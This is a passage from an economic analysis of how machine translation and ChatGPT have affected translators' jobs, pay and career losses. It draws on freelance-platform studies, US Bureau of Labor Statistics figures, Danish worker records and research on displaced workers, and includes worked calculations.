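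Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained, while Liu and colleagues found that demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Qiao and colleagues used construction design as their comparison group. Ten of the thirteen occupations they examined improved relative to construction design after ChatGPT's release, including photographers, whose earnings rose by an estimated 177 percent. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have nearly tripled photographers' incomes within a year. Construction designers probably had a bad 2023 for unrelated reasons, in which case the comparison makes other occupations look better than they were and understates translators' losses. Translation shows a loss against every comparison group, so the evidence that translators lost is much stronger than the evidence on how much they lost.

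### Spending since 2023

The platform figures for translation above all end in 2023, before several generations of language models, Gemini in Google Translate and free speech translation through headphones. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) has more recent data, though not on translation specifically. Stevens works for Ramp, an American company that handles card payments and invoices for businesses, and used its records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

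The sample consists of firms that bought from freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The platforms' share of their spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought from the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the second quarter of 2025.

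Some of this fall in spending would have happened without AI. A firm that hired a freelancer to translate its website in 2022 may not need a translator in 2025, and firms that started using the platforms after mid-2022 are not in the sample. When a group is selected because its members were buying, its spending tends to fall afterwards. It would help to know how many 2018 buyers had stopped by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

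Stevens partly deals with this by comparing firms that relied heavily on freelancers with firms that relied on them less. The heavy users cut platform spending more and took up AI earlier. For each dollar they cut from platform spending, they spent about 3 cents more on AI, compared with 30 cents in a middle group. Neither figure includes the time employees now spend writing prompts and checking results, so both overstate the saving. The heaviest users also had unusually high spending in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so some of their later fall may be a return to normal.

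The Ramp data have a further gap for translation. Stevens left out Google and Microsoft because their AI products are hard to identify in payment records, and a firm that uses the free version of Google Translate pays nothing. Such a firm would appear to have stopped buying translation without buying a replacement.

### What a 29.7 percent fall in earnings means

Only about 19 percent of the monthly records for translators include a translation job with a price, so in most months most of these translators earned nothing from translation. Qiao and colleagues' 29.7 percent figure therefore doesn't show that a typical translator who earned $1,000 a month now earned $703.

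Qiao and colleagues compared the logarithms of earnings, a common way to measure percentage changes. They estimated a difference of −0.353 and, since e^−0.353 = 0.703, reported a fall of 29.7 percent. Zero has no logarithm, but their calculation includes all 36,416 monthly records (2,276 people times 16 months), so they must have added a number to each amount first. The usual choice is 1, which Liu and colleagues say they used, and the rest of this calculation assumes the same.

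With that adjustment, a month without earnings scores ln(1) = 0. A month with one job at the average price of about $320 scores ln(321) = 5.77. Suppose the share of months with such a job falls by 6.1 percentage points and nothing else changes. The average score then falls by

0.061 × 5.77 ≈ 0.353,

which is the whole reported effect. Nobody in this example takes a pay cut, and some translators simply have more months without work.

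Another result in the study suggests that something close to this happened. Qiao and colleagues measured translation's share of all the jobs a translator took in a month, counting months without translation work as zero. That share fell by 5.7 percentage points. It is usually close to 100 percent in months with translation work, so a drop of about six points in the chance of getting any translation work in a month would explain the fall.

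If each lost month had contained only one job, the number of jobs would have fallen by about 4 percent, but the measured fall was 9 percent. Either the lost months would have averaged more than one job, or translators who still had work also had less of it.

The same −0.353 can mean very different dollar losses, depending on how much a translator would have earned in the lost months of work. The average translator in the data earned about $112 a month, including months with no earnings.

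| Earnings in each lost month | Fall in the chance of having work | Average loss per translator per month | Loss as a share of $112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9.0 points | $4.50 | 4% |
| $320 | 6.1 points | $19.60 | 18% |
| $587 (the average for a month with work) | 5.5 points | $32.50 | 29% |
| $1,000 | 5.1 points | $51.10 | 46% |

If the chance of work fell by around six points, as the second result suggests, the loss was probably between 14 and 25 percent of average earnings. This estimate is rough because it ignores changes in the earnings of people who kept working, and because the $112 covers all active translators on the platform, not only the matched ones.

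The result also depends on the currency unit, which should not affect it. The same loss of months with $320 in earnings would have come out as a 47 percent fall if the researchers had recorded earnings in cents, and as a fall of less than 2 percent if they had used thousands of dollars. Adding 1 means adding a cent in the first case and a thousand dollars in the second, so the jump from zero to one job looks much larger in cents.

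The 66.5 percent gain for web developers has the same problem. Their average job paid $2,226, so a rise of 6.6 percentage points in the chance of having a job would produce the whole estimate. Liu and colleagues' figures for the value of work are probably affected less because they total earnings across whole markets. But small markets can also have months without a sale.

Studies could avoid most of this problem by separately reporting the change in the share of translators with any work and the change in average dollars earned, including translators who earned nothing. The first shows how many people lost all their work on the platform in a given month. The second can be multiplied by the number of translators to estimate total losses. Multiplying the 29.7 percent by the platform's total translation earnings could give an answer that is roughly right or several times too large, with no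 way to tell which.

### Which freelancers lose most

Experience seems to have protected translators less than one would expect. When Qiao and colleagues split the translators at the median number of past jobs, the less experienced half lost about 4 percent of their jobs and the more experienced half about 14 percent. Their earnings fell by an estimated 21 and 38 percent respectively, though that difference is only marginally significant.

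This is partly because a translator who used to get one job every six months has little to lose, whereas one who worked every month can lose work in any month. The finding that experienced translators were more likely to leave the platform is indirect. Qiao and colleagues measured a larger drop in their jobs and offered leaving as one explanation. The other explanation is that clients stopped paying for a long track record once the free alternative was good enough. An experienced translator who left for better-paid work elsewhere and one who ran out of clients look the same in the data.

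Hui and co-authors followed freelancers' work histories on Upwork (summarised in their Brookings article *Is generative AI a job killer?*). According to Rajpal, they found that top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings like everyone else, and perhaps more. The evidence that they lost more is thin, and the review *AI and jobs* notes that high-quality workers' losses were not always statistically significant. Teutloff and colleagues compared demand by the experience level clients asked for, and found that it fell 17 percent for novices, 24 percent for intermediate freelancers and 26 percent for veterans. These figures are too close together to rank the three groups.

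Whether a freelancer can move to other work seems to matter more. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers who relied entirely on exposed work, and stayed in it, earned 20.8 percent less than those in less exposed markets. Those who shifted towards programming, where the average job paid about 44 percent more, had no measurable loss. Freelancers with a perfect rating raised the programming share of their bids by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

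These results can't show that a translator who learns to program would avoid the loss. People who switched probably expected to succeed, and some may have already known how to program. ChatGPT could write much of the code for them, but also for their clients, and freelancers were crowding into programming while demand for it was falling.

Qiao and colleagues found about the same percentage effect for translators in the United States as for those elsewhere, which makes sense if clients stopped posting jobs. The consequences differ much more by country. Liu and colleagues calculate that freelancers with regular earnings on the platform they studied made an average of $493 a month, or $5,916 a year. About 92 percent of the platform's freelancers come from developing economies, where average income per person is about $6,800. Losing about a fifth of those earnings, roughly $1,230 a year, takes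 a large part of a living from someone in a poor country, while for someone in a rich country who translates at weekends it might be the cost of a holiday.

### From platform records to a profession

A client who likes a translator can hire her directly next time and avoid the platform's fee. Her work for that client then disappears from the platform's records, even though she still has it. If this happens as often in the comparison group, it cancels out. It would distort the results if ChatGPT made it more common, for instance because translators facing more rivals tried harder to get clients to hire them directly.

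Freelancers also do more than one kind of work. Only 64.5 percent of the jobs accepted by the translators in Qiao and colleagues' study were translation, and the 29.7 percent figure covers only those jobs. A translator who lost $100 of translation work and picked up $100 of copy-editing would appear in the study as having lost $100. The figure is useful for studying the translation market, but it overstates the income lost by translators who replace some of that work.

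The comparison groups are a bigger worry, because AI may affect them too. Teutloff and colleagues' unaffected group included graphic design, just as image generators were spreading, though leaving it out barely changed their results. A subtler problem is that clients and workers can move between the groups. Suppose a platform has 100 translation jobs and 100 design jobs, and clients use AI for five of the translations and spend the savings on five more design jobs. Translation falls to 95 and design rises to 105, so the comparison shows a loss of ten translation jobs when only five were lost. Part of the 17 percent growth in Teutloff and colleagues' comparison group could be spending that moved in this way. Workers who move can instead make translators' losses look smaller, because displaced translators who bid for the comparison group's jobs push down earnings there.

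Researchers can account for people who leave more easily with platform records than with surveys, provided they keep those people in the sample. Qiao and colleagues did this by recording zeros for every month after a translator's last job. Liu and colleagues needed bids from both before and after ChatGPT to see who switched fields, so their estimates for individual freelancers cover 132,260 of about two million people. Those people sent 60 percent of all bids, but the sample excludes anyone who stopped bidding as soon as ChatGPT appeared, so the 20.8 percent loss applies only to those who continued. Neither study counts people who would have joined the platform as translators in 2023 but didn't.

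The platforms also mainly cover the part of the profession that does small, low-paid jobs. The average translator's $112 a month is too little to live on in any rich country. When translators on Qiao and colleagues' platform charged by the hour, they asked an average of $21.61, well below the roughly €35 that agencies paid in Belgium. Platform clients tend to want jobs done quickly, and about half of the postings that Teutloff and colleagues studied were for three weeks or less. Sworn translators of court documents and interpreters on hospital staff get little work through platforms.

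Clients with short, one-off jobs and no legal need for a signature could switch to ChatGPT on the day it came out, while a company with an agency contract might wait for it to expire. The 2023 declines on the platforms were therefore probably larger than those across the profession that year. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because slower clients had had three more years to switch by then.

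## What employment and wage statistics show

Data from freelance platforms mostly cover small, urgent jobs. Government surveys also cover hospital staff interpreters and freelancers who find clients by word of mouth, and they go back much further. But they come out only once a year and group very different kinds of work under one heading.

### Translators in 695 local markets

Frey's estimate that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation comes from data of this kind. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the years after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. They used how often people in each place searched for it on Google as a proxy for how much they used it. Their employment data came from the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau questionnaire, according to Coconote's *AI Impact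 on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study. The survey goes to households, so it includes self-employed translators, but it asks about people's main job, so it misses, for example, a teacher who translates in the evenings.

Translator employment grew more slowly where interest in Google Translate was higher. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less employment growth. For example, if a market with 400 translators grows by 25 percent, it reaches 500. A second market of the same size, where use rises by 10 points more, should grow by 18 percent, to 472. The second market still gains 72 jobs, but the estimated effect is 28 fewer than it would otherwise have gained.

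Slower growth could have other causes. A hospital that cuts its interpreters might push patients towards Google Translate, in which case the job losses would cause the searches. A city with many new immigrants probably has both more searches and more work for interpreters, which could also hide some of the harm to interpreters' employment.

To deal with such problems, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the software but has no other connection to translators' jobs. For example, if a phone company had installed the app on its phones in only some states, for reasons unrelated to translators' jobs, researchers could compare those jobs between the two groups of states and ignore every other reason why use differs. No test can prove that an instrument has no other connection to the outcome, so its value depends on how plausible that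 is. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where the software should have had no effect, such as on an unrelated occupation. Finding an effect there would cast doubt on the main result. Both checks supported the main result.

The search data are probably the weakest part of the evidence. People who have the app on their phones have little reason to search for its name, so searches could level off where use is heaviest. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes relays another objection from Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company wxrks, that most translation work comes from big companies, which buy through procurement teams and long contracts. He is right that searches are a poor measure of what those buyers do. But a noisy proxy usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, unless the errors are correlated with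 something else that hurts translators.

Fairman also suggests that the missing jobs may have moved to countries such as Brazil or Vietnam. A count of American jobs can't rule that out. But this would explain the result only if companies had moved more work abroad from the places where people searched more for Google Translate.

The national total is less certain than the local pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 58,400 translators and interpreters in 2010 and, as the trade publication Slator reported, 78,300 in 2023, a rise of 34 percent. Adding the missing 28,000 brings the 2023 figure to 106,300, which would mean a rise of 82 percent, or about 4.7 percent a year instead of 2.3. This check is rough because it mixes two different surveys. Growth that fast is a large assumption, though it is possible in a period of high immigration and expanding online trade.

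### Jobs that never existed

Summaries of the study sometimes confuse layoffs with jobs that were never created. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) refers to "a decline in translator employment" in areas with high adoption, whereas Frey's own essay describes jobs that never emerged. The people who lost out are mostly those who would have become translators but did something else, usually without knowing that software was part of the reason.

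How much the would-be translators lost depends on what they did instead. At the 2025 median salary for translators, $60,170, 28,000 jobs would pay about $1.7 billion a year. If the would-be translators instead earned $50,980, the median for all American occupations, they lost $9,190 each, or about $257 million together, per year. Neither figure includes the time and tuition that some of them had already spent on languages, or the losses of working translators who kept their jobs but found it harder to ask for a raise.

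Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short summary of the study, reports that translators' pay dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered as they moved to complex work that the software couldn't do. So the study has evidence of fewer jobs, but not of lasting pay cuts for the people in them. Pay might also have recovered partly because the lowest-paid translators left.

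The Financial Times found that American translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked around 2010 and then began to decline. Their pay can recover in dollars during such a decline if average pay rises faster.

### Language skills in other jobs

The slower growth in demand for foreign languages, which Frey reported for places with heavy use of machine translation, extended across business, healthcare and education. But job advertisements don't show what happened to pay. A clinic that drops "Spanish preferred" from its advertisement may still hire a bilingual nurse but no longer pay extra for the skill. Such losses are tiny for each person but could add up. If a million workers who use a second language each earned ten cents an hour less as a result, over 2,000 hours a year, they would lose $200 million a year between them. That is in the same range as the $257 million above,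 although none of them would think they had lost a job to AI.

### The official American figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* lists 73,900 jobs in 2025, with a median salary of $60,170. It projects 75,400 jobs by 2035, a rise of 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Slator's report on the earlier edition allows a comparison over two years. The counts below are the Bureau's total multiplied by each group's share. The Bureau rounds those shares, so each count could be off by about 400.

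| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 78,300 | 73,900 |
| Self-employed | 25,100 (32%) | 20,700 (28%) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 20,400 (26%) | 22,200 (30%) |
| Education | 14,100 (18%) | 11,100 (15%) |
| Hospitals | 4,700 (6%) | 5,200 (7%) |
| Government, excluding schools and hospitals | 3,900 (5%) | 3,700 (5%) |
| Growth projected over the next ten years | 1,800 | 1,500 |

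The total fell by 5.6 percent in the first two years of a decade for which the Bureau had projected growth. Almost all of the decline was among the self-employed, whose number fell by about 17 percent, while the number of employees was around 53,200 in both years. This agrees with the platform evidence that freelancers have suffered most since ChatGPT's release.

This comparison is weak evidence. The same official count rose by 8,900 between 2021 and 2023, from 69,400 to 78,300, then fell by 4,400 over the next two years. Translation was probably not booming to that extent in 2022. Self-employed translators are a small group in a national survey, so a few more or fewer in the sample can change the estimate a lot.

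The decline could also have happened with few dismissals. The Bureau expects about 6,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If that many leave each year, the profession can shrink by 2,200 a year when about a third of them aren't replaced.

The projection of slight growth relies on several sources of demand, including military and national-security work and video calls that deaf people make through sign language interpreters. It also relies on the judgement that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases, which appeared in nearly identical words in the previous edition. If that judgement is already out of date for much written work, the projection for translators is too high, even if the one for sign language interpreters is right.

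### Pay since 2023

The median salary rose from $57,090 in May 2023 to $60,170 in May 2025, or by 5.4 percent. American consumer prices rose by about 5.7 percent over the same two years, so the real change was

60,170 ÷ (57,090 × 1.057) ≈ 0.997,

a fall of 0.3 percent, or about $170 a year. For practical purposes, pay stood still.

Translators' pay seems to have done worse from 2024 to 2025 than from 2023 to 2024. Slator gives the 2024 median as $59,940 a year and $28.58 an hour, but the hourly figure comes to about $59,440 over a standard year of 2,080 hours. The lower number is probably correct, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figure for 2025 equals its hourly figure multiplied by 2,080. On that basis, translators' median pay rose by 4.1 percent in the first year and 1.2 percent in the second, when prices rose by about 2.4 percent and the median for all occupations rose by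 3.0 percent. The median translator earned 20 percent more than the median American employee in 2024 and 18 percent more in 2025.

The Financial Times reported that typical wages for translators are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, which seems to contradict this. The discrepancy probably comes from comparing a median with a mean. A small number of very high earners pull up the mean for the whole economy, which was about $67,900 in 2024, compared with $64,950 for translators. The median translator can therefore earn more than the median employee but still earn less than the economy-wide mean.

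### People the totals leave out

The Bureau's pay figures exclude self-employed workers, who hold 28 percent of the jobs and are the group most exposed to falling rates. If a freelancer's income halves, the median salary does not change. If a staff translator loses her post and goes freelance, her old salary drops out of the data and her new income is not counted. The median can even rise when low-paid people leave, as average rates in surveys can, so median pay can stay flat while individual translators lose much of their income.

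Interpreters and translators also share one occupational category, although software has so far replaced much more written translation than interpreting. If 30,000 of 75,000 jobs belonged to translators and 45,000 to interpreters, a 16 percent fall among translators and a 14 percent rise among interpreters would produce the 2 percent total growth that the Bureau projects. The category also includes sign language interpreters in schools, so the fall in education jobs in the table may reflect school budgets more than software.

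Median wages can also change because people move between employers. Between 2024 and 2025 the median rose by about 6 percent in government, 3.5 percent in hospitals, 3 percent in professional services and 1 percent in education. The overall median rose by only 1.2 percent, possibly because employment shifted towards lower-paid industries. Professional services, where the number of jobs grew most, had the lowest median of the four.

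The Financial Times adjusted for growth in the workforce by calculating translators' share of all American employment. The number of translators rose steeply until around 2010 and then grew very slowly, and their share is now almost 20 percent below its peak. A falling share overstates the fall in numbers when total employment is growing. If total employment had grown 5 percent since the peak, a 20 percent lower share would mean 16 percent fewer translators.

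The newspaper attributes the recent fall to newer AI translation products. But its figures cover only employees, and the table above shows hardly any change in their number between 2023 and 2025. If the two sources count employees the same way, most of the fall came before 2023. Language models can't have caused that part, but the neural translation systems of the late 2010s could have, and so could the pandemic, which emptied courtrooms, schools and conference halls.

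### Steady vacancies from 2015 to 2019

Evidence from several other countries looks better for translators. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, used online job advertisements to track demand for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. The period is useful to study because Google switched to neural translation in the middle of it. Demand held steady, according to *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, a summary by Lightcast, which supplies data on job advertisements.

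Steady demand is still compatible with Llanos-Paredes and Frey's result, because vacancies might have risen without the software. Vacancies also don't measure the number of jobs. Employers can advertise as many posts as before in an occupation that has stopped growing, when nearly every opening replaces someone who left. Employers rarely advertise for freelancers, since agencies have their own lists of people to call. OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) also defines "language professionals" broadly, including linguists as well as translators and interpreters.

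The content of language professionals' jobs was changing. In the EU countries in the study, 1.4 percent of advertisements for language professionals listed core AI skills in 2015 and 3.6 percent in 2019. In English-speaking countries the share was about one in ten. Some of those employers may have been hiring linguists to help build translation software. If so, part of the steady demand for language professionals came from developing the technology that was competing with translators.

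In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes a later report that found a growing decline in vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including posts that require several years' experience. That report covers at-risk occupations in general, so it doesn't show whether translators have done better or worse than the rest.

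### Danish employees through 2024

The most careful evidence that AI has had little effect on wages so far comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. The latest survey, from late 2024, covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They used difference-in-differences to compare people who had taken up AI chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after the tools arrived.

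One study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent ($1,200 a year on a $60,000 salary) by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for people who used a chatbot every day and at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where employment and hiring didn't change either.

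The study's 11 occupations do not include translators. The closest are journalists and marketing professionals, who also write for a living. The study is still relevant to translators because it tests whether white-collar employees' pay changes quickly when AI becomes able to do part of their job.

### Employment status, period or occupation

The Danish and platform results look hard to reconcile. Here are the main studies side by side.

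| Source | People or jobs covered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llanos-Paredes and Frey | US translators and interpreters | 2010–2023 | About 28,000 fewer jobs than expected |
| *Not lost in translation* | Advertised posts for language professionals, 10 countries | 2015–2019 | Steady demand |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US translators and interpreters | 2023–2025 | Fewer self-employed, same number of employees |
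| Qiao and colleagues | Freelance translators on one platform | 2022–2023 | 9% fewer jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish employees in 11 other occupations | To December 2024 | No effect above 2% |

New translation projects on the major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, cited by the Financial Times. The Danish study covers the same two years, so timing can't explain the difference between employees in Denmark and freelancers online.

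The type of work explains some of the difference, since translating a text is much closer to what a language model does than teaching a class. But freelance copywriters also lost a large part of their market in this period, while the pay of Danish journalists and marketing staff did not change, so being an employee seems to have made a difference for roughly similar writing work. A client can stop ordering translations at any time and has no other tasks to give a freelancer paid by the word. An employer has to dismiss someone or wait for her to leave, and can give her other work in the meantime. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job.

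The Danish study may also miss losses among translators because it compares people who use chatbots with people who don't, whereas translators lose work mainly when their clients use chatbots. Suppose an agency employs ten translators, five of whom use ChatGPT, and all ten lose a fifth of their income because customers now translate their own documents. Comparing the five users with the five non-users would show no effect. The Danish result is strong evidence that using a chatbot doesn't change an employee's pay, but weaker evidence that chatbots haven't reduced demand for an occupation.

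Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as researchers had found in the United States. It fell whether or not their employers had adopted chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption didn't cause the fall. That is reasonable if firms use AI to replace their own staff. But in a profession like translation, where customers do much of the replacing, the same pattern could appear even if AI were the main cause.

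Translation can also move to people whom the statistics count under another occupation. At Danish workplaces that promote chatbots, about 17 percent of users reported taking on entirely new tasks because of them, including drafting text and checking AI output. If a marketing assistant now translates the company newsletter with ChatGPT and corrects the result, the company stops buying that translation. The assistant's pay and hours stay the same, and official records still list her as a marketing employee. The freelancer who used to translate the newsletter was never on the company's payroll, so those records don't show her loss either.

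## What losing a translation career costs

When a company stops paying a freelancer to translate its newsletter, she loses the fee for every year she would have kept the client. If enough clients leave, she has to find other work, which may take months and will probably pay less. The cost of losing her career is the sum of these losses over the years, but yearly statistics show only one year's losses at a time.

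### Turning one bad year into a lifetime loss

The cost of losing a translation career includes time without work and retraining, but the largest part is usually lower pay in the next job. Some of a legal translator's income comes from her knowledge of Spanish property law, and she loses that income if she becomes an office manager.

In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020), Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury studied Americans who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Most of the lost earnings came from lower hourly pay, which recovered slowly at best. Losing a job at an employer that paid all its workers well explained only 11 percent of the loss. Workers seem to have lost earnings mainly because their next employer didn't need some of their skills and because their old job had suited them unusually well.

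Economists also discount future losses, because money in hand can earn interest. At 3 percent, $100 today grows to $103 in a year, so losing $103 next year is equivalent to losing $100 now. If r is the discount rate and L₁, L₂, L₃ are the losses in successive years, then

present value = L₁ + L₂ / (1 + r) + L₃ / (1 + r)² + …

Suppose a 45-year-old translator earns $60,000 a year, about the American median, and would have earned the same after inflation until she turned 65. Then her clients switch to software. In the first year she earns only half her usual income and spends $10,000 on a course, so she loses $40,000. For the next 19 years she earns $48,000 in another job, $12,000 a year less than before. At a 3 percent discount rate, those 19 losses are worth about $172,000 today, and the total is

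$40,000 + $172,000 = $212,000,

or about three and a half years' income. An income survey in the first year would pick up $30,000 of it.

The $172,000 is roughly what her translation skills were still worth. Adding the cost of her translation degree would count the same skills twice, because her higher pay was the return on that degree.

| Change to the example | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|
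| None | $212,000 |
| Discount rate of 7 percent | $164,000 |
| Pay catches up after five years in the new job | $95,000 |
| She is 60 and finds a new job on the same terms | $85,000 |
| She is 60 and never works again | $283,000 |

The last row overstates her loss of well-being, because she gains free time and may have a pension. Otherwise, the result depends mostly on how long the pay gap lasts, which can be a long time. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) reports that men who lost jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s earned 30 percent less at first and still 20 percent less after 15 to 20 years. An older Hamilton Project paper estimates that long-serving American workers typically lose about $220,000 by retirement, and that those who have to change occupation lose much more.

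Retraining might close part of the gap. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* compares displaced workers from AI-exposed jobs who took training with similar workers who got only job-search help. The trainees earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or $5,880 a year, which would make up almost half of the translator's $12,000 gap. But the workers sampled had relatively low incomes, and the gain was 29 percent smaller for those who trained for AI-intensive work than for those who chose more general courses.

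A translator working in Irish told CNN in January 2026 that he had lost about 70 percent of his income. If his income recovered after a year, he would have lost 0.7 years of his former pay. If it stayed that low for 20 years, the present value of his losses, discounted at 3 percent a year, would be nearly 11 years of that pay. His actual loss depends on what he does next, and the average loss among translators can't be inferred from his case.

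### Leaving an occupation as it shrinks

Nobody has followed a large group of displaced translators for decades, so the best long-run evidence comes from other occupations. Edin, Evans and colleagues (*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, 2022) used Swedish records to follow about 877,000 people who were 25 to 36 in 1985. They compared people whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations didn't. An occupation counted as declining if its American counterpart lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016, as typing and welding did.

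Over 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total than people of the same sex, age, education, region and earlier income, and about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Both figures probably overstate the harm, since the comparison workers may have gained from the same technological change.

Workers limited their losses mainly by changing occupations. Only 29 percent of the sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and the share was about 14 percentage points lower among those who had started in a declining occupation. Many of those workers left before they were dismissed.

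In the worked example, the translator loses 23 percent of the present value of her remaining career earnings, far more than the Swedish average of 2 to 5 percent. That average includes people who moved to equally good jobs, whereas the example follows someone who lost her clients and then took a pay cut. Any shrinking profession has both kinds of people, so multiplying her $212,000 loss by the number of translators would greatly exaggerate the total loss.

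The Swedish results also give a rough estimate of the average translator's loss. Edin and colleagues found that career earnings fell by 0.08 to 0.13 percent for each 1 percent by which employment in an occupation fell behind. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's estimate implies that the United States had 78,300 translators in 2023 instead of about 106,300, a gap of ln(106,300 ÷ 78,300) ≈ 0.31. Multiplying this gap by 0.08 and 0.13 gives a loss of about 2.5 to 4 percent, or $23,000 to $37,000 for a translator with 20 years left to work. This assumes that American translators could change occupation as easily as Swedish workers did.

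Losing a career may be harder for translators than it was for workers in Sweden's declining occupations. Those occupations employed less educated people than the rest, and Edin and colleagues warn that skilled professionals could lose more because they have invested heavily in skills specific to one occupation. The Swedish decline was also slow. In the strictest comparison, no loss appeared for the first five to ten years, whereas freelance translators on one platform had lost work within months of ChatGPT's release. Swedish employers could shrink an occupation by not replacing people who retired, and the state paid for retraining. Freelancers have no employer to manage the decline this way, though they can move into other work one client at a time.

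Workers who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about 1.5 to 6 percent of their earnings, a loss similar to the younger group's. About half of their lost working time came from retiring slightly earlier.

Low earners did much worse. People in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range lost 8 to 11 percent of their career earnings. Simple economic theory predicts that high earners would lose more. In Edin and colleagues' example of typists who could become cashiers, the best typists lose the most because a brilliant typist may be only an average cashier. Capable people probably also find new jobs faster, which outweighs this effect.

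It isn't clear which effect is stronger for translators. On the platform Qiao and colleagues studied, the more experienced half of them lost more jobs, as the simple theory predicts. But the platform's data don't show what they earned elsewhere, and someone with 20 years of contacts in law firms may have been the first to find other work.

### Why the next job pays less

Technology can also make a sudden job loss more expensive. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Braxton and Taska measured how quickly each American occupation was changing by comparing the share of its online vacancies that asked for computer or software skills in 2007 and 2017. They combined this with survey data on workers who had lost a job through no fault of their own. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

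The study's *Online Appendix* (2022) covers 6,742 displaced workers. If one occupation's computer requirements had grown one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more than another's, its workers lost about 3.4 percent more of their earnings. The effect was almost the same for people aged 25 to 44 and 45 to 65, and for people with more and less than 14 years of education. So higher education is unlikely to protect translators from this kind of loss.

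People who changed occupation accounted for the larger losses. Those without the new skills moved to jobs where their old skills still counted but earned less. Nearly 80 percent of people who switched from the fastest-changing occupations went to work that required less computer knowledge, compared with about 30 percent of those who switched from the slowest-changing ones. A translator who becomes a school secretary would fit this pattern.

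The comparison with translation is imperfect, because the occupations with fast-growing computer requirements weren't shrinking on average, and their average pay was rising. A displaced architect who learned the new design software could return to a healthy profession, but a translator who learns post-editing software returns to one in which rates are falling. Bana used the same American survey of displaced workers and found that people from shrinking occupations were out of work longer and earned less once they found a job. So the Braxton and Taska results may understate what translators lose.

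The survey also covers job loss, which is hard to apply to a freelancer whose orders dwindle over three years, because there may be no date on which she became unemployed.

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Manning and Aguirre tried to predict which occupations would cope worst with job loss. They scored each one on its workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, how dense their local labour markets are, and how many of them are 55 or older. Interpreters and translators rank higher than only 29 percent of American workers, while marketing managers are at the top. By the measure they used, 82 percent of translators' work is exposed to AI, the largest share among the occupations they list as highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

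The score is an average of four equally weighted factors, so it can't be converted into lost income. It also doesn't show the large differences within the profession, for example between a court interpreter in New York and a subtitler in a small town. Evidence on individual factors, such as education, is mixed. According to Manning and Aguirre's review, one study found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3 percent, while another found smaller losses among more educated people. The evidence on age is more consistent. One American study found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

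### What earnings miss

Losing a job can damage people's health. Manning and Aguirre cite studies that found higher mortality after displacement, and lasting depressive symptoms among older workers with below-average wealth. Education seems to protect somewhat against depression, while having held a prestigious occupation makes it more likely, so translators' risk might be higher or lower than other workers'. Most of this research concerns people who lost a job on a known date. Nobody knows whether a freelancer's slow loss of clients does less harm to health because it is gradual, or more because it goes on for years.

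Many translators also chose the work because they like it, and changes to the work can make it less enjoyable without reducing their income. Čermoch, the Czech subtitler, complained that post-editing takes away the parts of the job he loves. Economists can value such a loss by asking how much extra pay would make up for it. If the translator in the example would need $5,000 a year more to be as happy in her new job as she was translating, her loss over 20 years rises by about $77,000. A translator who keeps her full income by post-editing could lose just as much enjoyment, but studies of earnings would not count that loss.

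Lost earnings can also overstate the harm. Freelancing is insecure, and some translators who leave it may be glad to have a steady salary, colleagues and paid holidays.

### People who would have become translators

The most detailed study of a job that machines almost eliminated is *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), which examines American telephone operators. AT&T introduced automatic dialling in different cities at different times between 1920 and 1940, so the study could compare operators in automated cities with operators elsewhere and with similar women from the same neighbourhoods. It followed the women by linking their census records ten years apart, even when they had changed their names on marriage.

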